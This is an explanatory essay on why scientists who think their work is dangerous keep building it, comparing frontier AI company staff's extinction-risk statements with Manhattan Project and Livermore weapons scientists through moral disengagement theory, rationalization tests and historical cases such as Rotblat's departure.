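# Why researchers who believe their work is dangerous keep building it: weapons scientists and frontier AI staff

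## The question, and how to tell a good reason from a rationalization

Scientists have repeatedly kept developing technologies they believed could cause mass death. The familiar cases are the physicists and biologists who built nuclear and biological weapons in the twentieth century. Anthropologists, sociologists and historians have spent decades trying to explain how those scientists lived with the work. In the 2020s the same question arose about companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because some senior staff at these "frontier AI" companies say openly that their work might kill everyone.

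On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious than OpenAI. According to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that he also conceded Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models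 was low and said the company was trying its best.

So two colleagues with much the same view of the danger did opposite things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) raised the public version of this puzzle by asking why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders think could destroy us.

The blogger Goedecke argues in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers do believe AI could be that dangerous, and that people in the field have been writing about it since the mid-2000s. He is responding to the simplest explanation for why they keep building it, which is that they don't really believe it is dangerous. After Coxon's post, skeptics called the fear a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to lift share prices, or said that anyone who truly believed it would be bombing data centers. Goedecke's reply answers the marketing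 theory fairly well. The bombing argument wrongly assumes that a belief about danger dictates a single course of action. Someone can hold the belief and conclude that the best response is to work inside the company, though it is hard to tell whether that conclusion is sound or merely convenient.

### Whether the reason controls the work

The reason a person gives for an action is a *justification* if they would stop if it proved false, and a *rationalization* if they would continue anyway. One way to tell them apart is to find a time when the stated reason stopped being true and check whether the work stopped or changed.

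Suppose a chemist says she makes nerve agents because the enemy has them, and inspectors then find that the enemy has destroyed its stock. If she resigns or moves to protective equipment, her reason was a justification. If she carries on and now says she is keeping a skilled team together, it was probably a rationalization. The standard example of someone who passed this test is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the atomic bomb project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb.

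The test measures whether a reason controls what a person does, not whether the reason is true. The chemist's claim about the enemy may have been accurate for ten years and still have been a rationalization the whole time, while a foolish reason can control a person completely. People also hold several reasons at once, and a researcher with two good ones can honestly keep going after losing one. It should raise suspicion when each new reason appears only after the last has failed and always supports staying in the same job. This pattern is much easier to spot when there is a *leaving condition*, a statement, written in advance, of what would make a person quit or an organization stop.

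A rationalization can also become a real reason over time. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the view of some psychologists that the reasons people voice mostly come after the fact and did not cause the behavior. But if other people adopt and repeat a very good after-the-fact reason, it may cause similar behavior later. A recruit might join a weapons laboratory for the salary, learn the official reason for its work from colleagues, and ten years later sincerely act on that reason.

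*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021), an economics paper, models people who adjust today's choice to make yesterday's look right. Their second choice depends on what they passed up the first time. If this applies to laboratories, a physicist who gave up a university chair to design warheads would have more to justify than a colleague who had no other offer, and should be slower to leave even if the two give identical reasons. That extension is conjecture, though it could be tested. The model is related to *cognitive dissonance*, the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct, and relieve the discomfort by changing one or the other. Someone with a mortgage and a half-finished project may well find it easier to change the belief than the conduct.

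### Compartments, replacements and professional identity

Writers on dangerous research come back to the same three mechanisms more than any others.

*Compartmentalization* can mean dividing work or knowledge so that each person sees only a part, or keeping one's moral judgment apart from one's work. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes how people whose jobs have become "detached subfunctions" shift their attention from the morality of what they do to the efficiency of their own part. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Widder and Nafus on a similar pattern among some software engineers, who saw the ethical consequences of their code as lying many steps further along the supply chain. Other engineers saw the problem but had no power to fix it. Divided knowledge explains little about Coxon or Hubinger,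 who plainly saw the whole, so if compartmentalization kept either of them at work, it must have been by separating their moral judgment from their work.

The *replacement argument* is the claim that if we do not build this, someone worse will, so it is better that we do. One student in the survey by Abdalla and colleagues gave a crude version, saying that if he or she turned the job down, the company would hire somebody cheaper abroad who would do far worse work. The argument holds only if a replacement exists and would be worse. When a whole company makes the argument, its entry into the field must also not speed everyone up. The argument can be correct, but it is hard to test, because people who take the job never see what would have happened if they had declined.

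*Professional identity* is a person's sense of themselves as a member of an occupation, including what its members admire and which questions they don't ask. Abdalla and colleagues quote a 2014 study by Cech in which engineering students at four colleges placed little value on public welfare in their picture of themselves as engineers. Professional identity can keep people at work without any argument for staying. If their colleagues never ask why they continue, they don't need an answer, and an observer may find no stated reason to test.

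### Bandura's eight forms of moral disengagement

In Albert Bandura's theory, most people keep themselves from doing wrong because they expect to think badly of themselves afterwards. He called the ways they switch off that self-blame *moral disengagement*, and he distinguished eight of them. The laboratory lines below are illustrations, not quotations.

| Form | What the person does | In a laboratory |
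|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy end | "Our warheads keep the peace." |
| Euphemistic labeling | Gives the harm a harmless name | A designer calls a bomb a "device." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the work beside something worse | "The other lab tests far less than we do." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the decision on an authority | "The president decides whether anyone uses it." |
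| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the deed over a group | "Four hundred people trained that model." |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Avoids or plays down the effects | A physicist never reads the casualty estimates. |
| Dehumanization | Strips the victims of human qualities | A biologist calls the people downwind "hosts." |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims, or circumstances | "They started this arms race." |

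Bandura's term "moral justification" refers to a style of talk, whether or not the reasons given are true or control the speaker's conduct. It differs from a justification in the sense defined above.

Bandura's evidence includes a 1975 experiment he ran with Underwood and Fromson, in which supervisors could punish people for poor problem-solving with electric shocks that, unknown to the supervisors, were never delivered. They chose harsher shocks when they decided as a group, and when the experimenters had described the recipients in animal terms. He also drew on real cases, such as Terpil, an American arms dealer who sold equipment to Idi Amin's regime in Uganda. Terpil took care not to learn what his customers did with his goods, and remarked that the staff of Dow Chemical could hardly have thought about the consequences of napalm either. Bandura found a network of respectable manufacturers,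 shippers and license brokers behind Terpil, each doing a small and apparently decent part. Disengagement also tends to be gradual. A prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men thought about it at home after the early executions, but by the end of 126 executions it was just another job to him.

Two of Bandura's mechanisms, displacement and diffusion of responsibility, apply easily to research laboratories, which have chains of command and large teams. Dehumanization applies poorly to someone who thinks AI might kill all humans, including their own children. Bandura's subjects also harmed particular people in the present, whereas a weapons designer or AI researcher changes the probability of a future catastrophe, and may sincerely think the work lowers it.

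That last possibility shows the main limit of the theory. Bandura begins with conduct he has already judged inhumane, such as torture or massacre, so every reason offered for it looks like an excuse. But people disagree about whether to judge a nuclear deterrent that way, or an AI company that says it exists to make AI safer. Bandura does usefully warn that weighing costs against benefits is "quite slippery" when the benefit is preventing a future threat, because people who already prefer a drastic option tend to judge the threat as graver. The replacement argument depends on a similar judgment about how bad the competitor would be, and the people making that judgment usually have a job that depends on the answer.

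### Sorting students' explanations

Abdalla and colleagues applied these categories to real answers in a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, 90 of whom were in their fourth year or had just graduated. When respondents ranked what mattered in their job search, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31 out of 7, and ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations, at 5.01. About 65 percent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

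The researchers then asked whether respondents minded their work serving military purposes, helping an employer who exploits workers, harming the environment, invading privacy or damaging mental health. For each issue, respondents chose one of four answers, from no concern to a concern strong enough to rule out any company involved, and had a box in which to explain their choice. Two of the researchers sorted the explanations into categories they developed as they read, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The most common category, covering 18 percent of respondents, was moral disengagement. One student, for instance, was relaxed about companies collecting data on millions of people because he or she had nothing to hide. The researchers count this kind of remark as minimizing harm.

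The 18 percent describes how people explained their *level of concern*, not how they explained taking a job, which Abdalla and colleagues covered in separate questions. They showed respondents who had voiced a concern and had also applied to a company with a record on that issue examples of the record, then asked whether this changed their minds. This comes close to the test of whether a reason controls conduct, and 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply. But only 12 to 17 final-year students or graduates answered on any one issue, and nobody followed up to see who withdrew an application. Even a "slight concern" was enough to prompt the question, though it committed a student only to avoiding the teams directly involved while still applying elsewhere in the company, so someone who chose that answer and applied to Amazon had acted consistently with it.

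A larger problem would remain even with ten thousand respondents, because a sound reason and an excuse can use the same words, and coders have only the words to go on. The student with nothing to hide might be dismissing the harm, or might have thought about it and found it small. Several respondents said that responsibility lay with legislators, which is a textbook displacement of responsibility but also a respectable view about who should regulate companies. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to go back later, tell the student who expects the company to hire somebody else that the post has been empty for a year, and see whether the student still applies. Oddly, the respondents who said that money and prestige mattered more to them than ethics do best on the test, because that reason, though perhaps not admirable, is quite likely the one that determines their choice.

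### Who joins, who stays, and whom researchers can reach

Nearly everyone in a laboratory might share a belief because the belief determines who joins and stays (*selection*), or because working there changes what people think (*socialization*). If selection explains it, newcomers already hold the belief on their first day, and hiring different people would change the laboratory. If socialization explains it, the belief grows with years of service, and different hires would eventually adopt it too.

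Selection and socialization are hard to distinguish even before anyone has started work. In the student survey, 83 percent of respondents from Waterloo and Toronto had applied to a large technology company, compared with 40 percent from Queen's, though these were small groups. Ambitious students may choose Waterloo and Toronto, or the recruiters and competitive culture there may make students ambitious. The survey also suggests a possible route for socialization. About 22 percent of respondents had a strong concern about working for a company that invades privacy, but only 1 percent thought this was the typical view in their field. People who think few others share their concern have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence then misleads others.

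Participant observation, in which a researcher spends months or years among the people under study, is the best way to see this. The observer hears jokes and shop talk that no questionnaire would prompt, notices which subjects make people go quiet, and can watch a newcomer change. But the observer sees only one site in one period, usually without access to the secret parts, and can't see anyone's motives directly. An interviewer can ask about motives, and can ask the most useful question, which is what would make the person stop. The answer is only a prediction, from someone with an image to protect. Coxon claimed, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and voice fear in private. If so, an interview on the record and a private conversation would yield different findings about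 the same person. Memoirs can recount private doubts and closed meetings that no outsider saw, but memoirists write knowing how things turned out and trying to make sense of their lives. Letters and minutes from the time are much better evidence, because the test depends on knowing what reason a person gave *before* it failed.

All these methods can mislead when researchers use them only on people who stayed. Imagine a laboratory where 100 scientists give the same reason for being there, but only 40 would leave if it stopped being true. When the reason no longer holds, those 40 leave. An anthropologist who arrives the following year meets the 60 who stayed anyway, and may conclude that the reason was a rationalization for everyone. An anthropologist who arrived a year earlier would have heard the same reason from all 100. A study of only those who stayed also can't show that, say, compartmentalization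 kept them there, since those who left may have compartmentalized just as much.

The remedy is to look for people who quit, people who turned the job down, and projects that never happened. Researchers have begun to study the last group. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why organizations abandon AI systems or never develop them, and the ethical concerns it finds include job losses and use in weapons. Most of those decisions are much smaller than whether to build a bomb or a superintelligence. Accounts from people who quit also call for some caution, because their resignation letters are not neutral and they too have a past choice to defend.

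## Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945: work that outlasted its original reason

Los Alamos was the laboratory in New Mexico where American, British and refugee scientists designed the first atomic bombs. It opened in the spring of 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the US Army's bomb program under General Leslie Groves, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as scientific director. Many of its physicists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence officers had found that Germany had no serious bomb project, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Work at the laboratory continued, if anything at a faster pace. The laboratory tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

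### Joining to deter Hitler

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized early in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible. His experiments had shown that a uranium atom gives off neutrons as it splits. Those neutrons could split further atoms, and he calculated that the chain reaction would take less than a microsecond, causing an enormous explosion. He tried to put it out of his mind. The Independent quotes him as later recalling that he was afraid somebody else would build the bomb, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur."

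In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat explained how he changed his mind. He believed that scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But Germans had done much of the research on fission, and he thought that they might not share his scruples and that Hitler could win the war with a bomb. He reasoned that the only way to stop Hitler from using one was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He concluded that the Allies should build the bomb as a deterrent, so that nobody would use it.

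It took him months to accept this. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, he described asking his old teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice in August 1939. Wertenstein refused to decide for him but said he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat, now back in Liverpool, proposed the research to his professor there, James Chadwick.

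Rotblat later decided that the argument was wrong. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he concluded that the threat of retaliation would not have stopped Hitler from using a bomb.

Fear of a German bomb was common. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the project, told younger critics in the Academy of Achievement's *Glenn Seaborg* that they had not lived through the terrifying time when he and his colleagues thought they were losing a race with Hitler. The fear was not quite universal, or at least not always decisive. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born and Lise Meitner, both refugees from the Nazis, would have nothing to do with the bomb. The fear was also mistaken. Rotblat wrote in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that Germany had practically abandoned its project as early as 1942, the year before Los Alamos opened.

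The officials in charge had never focused on Germany as much as many of the scientists assumed. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites the minutes of a meeting of the project's Military Policy Committee on May 5, 1943, when Los Alamos was a few weeks old. The members thought the best first target would be a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Several historians have searched the documents and found no evidence that anyone systematically considered dropping it in Europe.

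So the change of purpose from Germany to Japan happened mostly in the scientists' minds. The fear of Germany could still have been sincere, since a country can hold a bomb to deter one enemy while planning to drop it on another. But although that fear led scientists to join, it didn't govern the project, so there was no reason to expect the work to stop when the fear ended.

### The atmosphere calculation

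Before Los Alamos existed, the project's leaders had considered one reason to stop. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might function, and one of them, Edward Teller, suggested that it might ignite the air. The heat of a fission explosion might make nearby nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat the next layer of air. If each layer gained more energy than it lost, the burning would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, calculated that the hot air would lose energy, mainly as radiation, faster than fusion could supply it.

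Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project. Compton wrote in a 1956 memoir that they agreed nobody should make the bomb unless the theorists could firmly establish that it would not explode the air or the sea. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In an interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, he said he would have stopped if the chance were above about three in a million. Bethe objected to this story because he thought the calculation had shown that ignition was impossible, not just unlikely. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, after the bombs had gone off. They also found that the energy losses always exceeded the gains, but added that the argument was complex, lacked good experimental support and needed more work.

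If Compton remembered correctly, this was a real condition for stopping, and strict enough to override even the argument that the Nazis would otherwise win. People who calculate a catastrophic risk and then proceed are not necessarily rationalizing, and in this case they were right about the physics. It was still an uncomfortable way to settle the question, because the people checking the danger wanted to build the bomb, and nobody outside the project knew there was anything to check. The condition also covered only an accident. Rotblat seems to have been the only one who treated the end of the German threat as a reason to stop.

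### What secrecy hid

Groves strictly compartmentalized the project to protect it. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium plant in Hanford, Washington, did not know they were making material for a bomb. Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, a sociological study of the director, argues that Groves used compartmentalization to control the scientists as well as to keep secrets. Groves insisted, for instance, that news about when the plants would deliver uranium and plutonium come mainly through him.

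Los Alamos was much more open. Oppenheimer defended a regular colloquium where scientists could exchange information across the whole project, which his colleagues saw as a victory over the Army. According to the Nuclear Museum, Rotblat went to these colloquia every week, and also to the Coordinating Council, where group heads reported on their work. Everyone in those rooms knew that they were designing a bomb and how its parts fitted together. Ignorance therefore can't explain why the physicists kept working, though it may explain why a machine operator at Oak Ridge did.

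Secrecy did keep other things from them. Chadwick, who moved to Washington in 1944 to head the British mission, heard intelligence about Germany before most people at Los Alamos. Sherwin recalled the physicist Philip Morrison telling him that until quite late he was trying to work out what the enemy was doing from German supply movements. Secrecy also kept people with doubts apart. Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, traveled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and heard scientists there discuss demonstrating the bomb before using it. But he said in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* that he never learned they had made a formal proposal to the government.

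### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and lodged with the Chadwicks. In March, Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, Rotblat recalled feeling that this betrayed an ally who was losing thousands of soldiers every day. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected after the war. The size of the American effort persuaded Rotblat that Germany could not be close to building a bomb. When he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave.

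Chadwick came back with news that the security officers had a thick file on Rotblat. It accused him of being a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file drew on his meetings with a young woman in Santa Fe, which had nothing to do with the project. It also described conversations that never took place, which he could prove because the agents had dated them. The chief of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to a 2005 article in The New York Review of Books, based on e-mails with Rotblat, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear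 weapons for the rest of his life and proposed an oath for scientists.

Nearly all of this comes from Rotblat's own accounts, given decades later, and they differ. In his 1985 essay, he gives weight to Groves's remark, Bohr's warnings and the news about Germany. By 2005 he was saying the remark had shocked him but had not made him leave. He told Sherwin that the decisive news came from Chadwick in October 1944, and kept to that date when Sherwin doubted it. The 2005 article connects the news with evidence found in Strasbourg by Alsos, an American mission investigating German nuclear research. The Allies did not enter Strasbourg until late November, so Chadwick can't have told him about that evidence in October.

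*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), his biographer Brown calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 version, though no less noble. Rotblat told Sherwin that the cover story was partly true, because he was worried about his wife. In the National Security Archive interview, he said he had seen almost from his arrival that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, but had carried on unhappily for most of a year in case the Germans found a shortcut. He still seems to have stopped because his original reason was gone, but even he took months to act on that, and he may have had more than one reason to leave.

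### Why the others stayed

In 1985 Rotblat said the motive he had heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were correct, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He counted all these people as a minority with a social conscience, and said most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

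His later accounts still give curiosity and Japan as motives, but not careers. In the National Security Archive interview he added anger at Japan's cruelty to prisoners, and said that people throw their moral values overboard in war. In 2001 he attributed much of the continued work to inertia. These are one man's impressions of other people's motives, and he had left under orders not to discuss the question with them.

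Wilson, at least, raised the question. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "impact of the gadget," and held it even though Oppenheimer warned him it would get him into trouble with security. About twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Brown notes that Rotblat had worked in Wilson's group. Rotblat had left weeks or months earlier over the same question, and had been ordered not to tell his colleagues why.

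Oppenheimer came too and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the founding conference of the United Nations would open in San Francisco in April, and argued that the delegates would design the postwar peace badly if they didn't know about the bomb. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep an untested bomb secret after the war. They left agreeing that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

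This was a serious argument, and anyone could check it against the date the United Nations Charter was signed. The delegates signed it on June 26, 1945, without knowing about the bomb, which Los Alamos tested three weeks later. If the argument had been the reason the work continued, missing the conference should at least have prompted another meeting. A defender could reply that the new organization still had to decide what to do about atomic energy, and that its General Assembly took up the subject in its first resolution in January 1946. But Wilson's account gives no sign that anyone reconsidered, and when he described the meeting in 1982, he called the conclusion a "rationalization." Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes him saying he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated.

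Byers reports that Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the BBC late in his life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. Germany's defeat had removed his reason for joining, but it had not occurred to him to reconsider. He called this immoral.

Oppenheimer gave the fullest list of reasons in a farewell speech on November 2, 1945, which the laboratory republished in 2023 as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos*. People had feared that the enemy would get the bomb first, though this fear "wore off a little" once victory was certain. Some were curious or wanted an adventure. Some thought the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it while the horror of war was fresh, and others thought the United States was the country least likely to misuse the bomb. Oppenheimer said he believed all of these reasons and thought he had given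 each of them at some time. But he said the real reason was that the work was an "organic necessity" and that "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

That is an appeal to professional identity. If scientists can't stop, it hardly matters which of the other reasons is true. The claim is also incorrect, since Rotblat left the project and Born and Meitner never worked on the bomb.

Thorpe's explanation depends less on what anyone believed. In August 1944 the first large shipment of enriched uranium arrived from Oak Ridge, and in September the Hanford reactor was ready. From then on the factories' production schedules set the pace at Los Alamos, and every month of delay counted as a loss to the war effort. In June, Oppenheimer had already taken control of the work on implosion, which detonates plutonium by squeezing it with explosives, from Seth Neddermeyer, the physicist who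 started it. Neddermeyer thought Oppenheimer had grown impatient with him for having "acted as though it were just a normal research situation." After a visiting colonel complained of slack hours, the laboratory installed a siren, which first sounded at 7:25 in the morning on October 2, 1944. If Rotblat remembered the month correctly, the news that there was no race with Germany came at about the same time.

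Thorpe argues that the schedule narrowed people's attention to the job at hand and left little room for moral questions. This fits Feynman's recollection very well but fits Wilson less well, because Wilson found time to hold a meeting.

In *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000), Thorpe and Shapin collected the recollections of people who had lived at Los Alamos, many of whom said that they had never had so much fun and that science had never been freer. Bethe called it the great time of their lives. Residents gave Oppenheimer much of the credit, although one colleague had said he couldn't run a hamburger stand, as the historian Steven Shapin recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023). Thorpe and Shapin argue that nobody was sure whether Los Alamos was an army base, a factory or a university, and that Oppenheimer's charisma persuaded the scientists it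 could be open and collegial, like a university. If so, the colloquium may have helped to keep people at work, because scientists who feel trusted and free have less reason to ask what the Army wants from them. Wilson was free to hold his meeting, and Oppenheimer attended and won the argument.

On March 27, 1945, Groves recorded a conversation with the undersecretary of war, who had asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard of nobody who was, and that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead."

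### Dissent at Chicago

Organized protest before Hiroshima began at the Chicago laboratory, which had developed the first reactors. Byers's explanation is that the laboratory had largely solved its main problems, so its scientists had time to think. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organized seminars anyway. One of them, John Simpson, recalled that because of the security rules, he did not know his seniors were discussing the same questions.

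One of those senior scientists was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped start the American project in 1939 by getting Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the dangers that would follow the war, including bombs smuggled into American cities by truck. Einstein wrote again, urging Roosevelt to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then went to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state. According to Szilard, Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians more manageable.

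On June 11 a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard and Seaborg, completed the Franck Report. They argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, it would lose support around the world, set off an arms race and damage the prospects for international control. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. Compton sent the report to the secretary of war with a covering note, which Byers reads as an attempt to blunt its effect. Four days later a panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The government's main advisory committee on the bomb had already recommended on June 1 that the bomb be used on Japan as soon as possible, and Byers says historians believe Truman made the decision that day.

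Szilard tried once more with a petition. In Chicago, 70 people signed the final version, dated July 17, the day after the test. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. Groves held on to the petition until August 1, and Truman probably never saw it. Szilard had also sent an earlier draft to Teller at Los Alamos. Teller talked to Oppenheimer and decided not to circulate it. At the Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, 67 scientists signed a separate petition that July, asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction.

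All of these protests came when the scientists had little leverage left. They had the most influence while the project still needed their work, but that was also when they were busiest and most afraid of Germany. By June 1945, a mass resignation in Chicago would hardly have delayed the bomb. The Franck committee and the petitioners objected to how the government would use the bombs, a decision the scientists had never controlled. They did not ask it to stop making them.

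### Whether they were right to stay

The strongest defense of those who stayed is based on what they knew at the time. Most of them lacked Chadwick's sources, and Germany fought on until May 8, 1945. A physicist who kept working through the winter in case the intelligence was wrong was being careful, as Rotblat had been for most of 1944. When Germany surrendered, the test was ten weeks away and large numbers of people were still dying in the war with Japan. Allied commanders planned to invade Japan on November 1 and expected terrible losses. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by that date without the bomb or an invasion. Historians still dispute that conclusion, and nobody at Los Alamos could have known it in the spring of 1945.

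Another version of the replacement argument doesn't depend on Hitler. Physicists in several countries had understood since 1939 that a bomb might be possible, so somebody would eventually build one. It might then be better for the bomb to appear in a democracy at the end of a terrible war, when governments were readier than usual to consider international control. Oppenheimer and Wilson both believed something like this, and the belief was not foolish. Its weakness is that the crash program itself brought the bomb forward, perhaps by years, and governments then failed to agree on any control.

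These arguments could have given someone sound reasons to stay at Los Alamos in 1945, but they don't show that many people stayed for those reasons. Feynman said he never thought about whether to stay, and Wilson's group relied on an argument that had stopped applying before the test.

The scientists' conduct after Japan surrendered reflects a little better on them. Many went back to their universities, with relief according to Thorpe and Shapin, and Wilson refused to do any more secret work. Perhaps they had been working to win the war rather than to beat Germany to the bomb. But leaving was now easy. The war was over, the bomb worked, and the universities wanted them back, so they would have left whether they were acting on firm principle or had simply finished an exciting job. Those who stayed on to design weapons in peacetime, or who joined the second weapons laboratory that opened at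 Livermore, California, in 1952, needed a reason that did not depend on the war.

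## Livermore in the 1980s: how a laboratory forms weapons scientists

By the 1980s, weapons scientists' usual reason for building bombs was deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Rotblat had joined the wartime project for the same reason, but he wanted to deter only Germany, and only during the war. Deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union had no obvious end date, so a scientist who accepted it could design bombs for a whole career.

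The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was in a small town about forty miles east of San Francisco. The University of California ran it for the US Department of Energy. Its scientists had designed the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile, and by the end of the decade it had about 8,000 employees and an annual budget of nearly $1 billion.

### An activist moves to Livermore

Hugh Gusterson, an English anthropologist, was campaigning in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons when his organization sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a Livermore weapons designer. Gusterson recalled in a New York Times interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), that he was shocked to find he liked Ramos. He later went to Stanford to study Africa, but began to wonder about doing fieldwork at Livermore instead.

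The father of an undergraduate in Gusterson's department designed weapons at Livermore. Gusterson drove over one evening to ask him whether his planned research was feasible. The man asked if Gusterson had brought a notebook, then spent three hours telling his life story. He had escaped from North Korea when he was young, learned physics in the United States and gone into weapons work to fight communism. He introduced Gusterson to colleagues, and Gusterson asked each person he interviewed to suggest others.

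He moved to the town in 1987. He told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in a 2008 interview that he had lived there for two years, in three houses, with people who worked at the laboratory. He went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles group and its basketball and baseball teams. His book about his time there, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996. According to *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (MIT News, 2002), he eventually taped more than 100 interviews with weapons scientists about their lives.

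Secrecy kept Gusterson from watching people at work, so he had to rely on interviews, as Yee (1998) points out in a review of his book, *Nuclear Rites*. He also found interviewees through other interviewees, which tends to produce a sample of people who are willing to talk, and their friends. But he printed fourteen pages of comments on the book by nine of the people in it, which gave his subjects a chance to object.

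Many of the scientists were liberals, and some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked in the civil rights movement. He had expected to find Reagan Republicans who feared a communist takeover. About three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians, mostly from moderate denominations. A few evangelical designers thought their bombs were part of God's plan to end the world, which troubled him. Most saw little conflict between their religion and their work because they were sure nobody would ever use the weapons. They also weren't afraid of the weapons.

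One former Vietnam War protester had finished graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. He decided that conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. This reasoning ruled out conventional weapons work when he had few other options, which is at least some evidence that it guided his choice and wasn't just an excuse for taking a job he needed.

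### From recruit to designer

People came to Livermore for different reasons. McMaster University's *Writing Problems* describes a designer, whom Gusterson calls Sylvia, who was a Japanese-American physicist. Her aunt had seen the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. Sylvia found the work interesting, but said she had joined partly because she feared big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. Others wanted good equipment and interesting physics. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that many disliked the idea of a university career, with its low pay, grant proposals and struggle for tenure, and thought industry would give them less freedom.

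Gusterson thinks the laboratory then changed its scientists. In a passage posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, he writes that the laboratory shapes their beliefs and vocabularies and also "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements." He describes several stages of this socialization.

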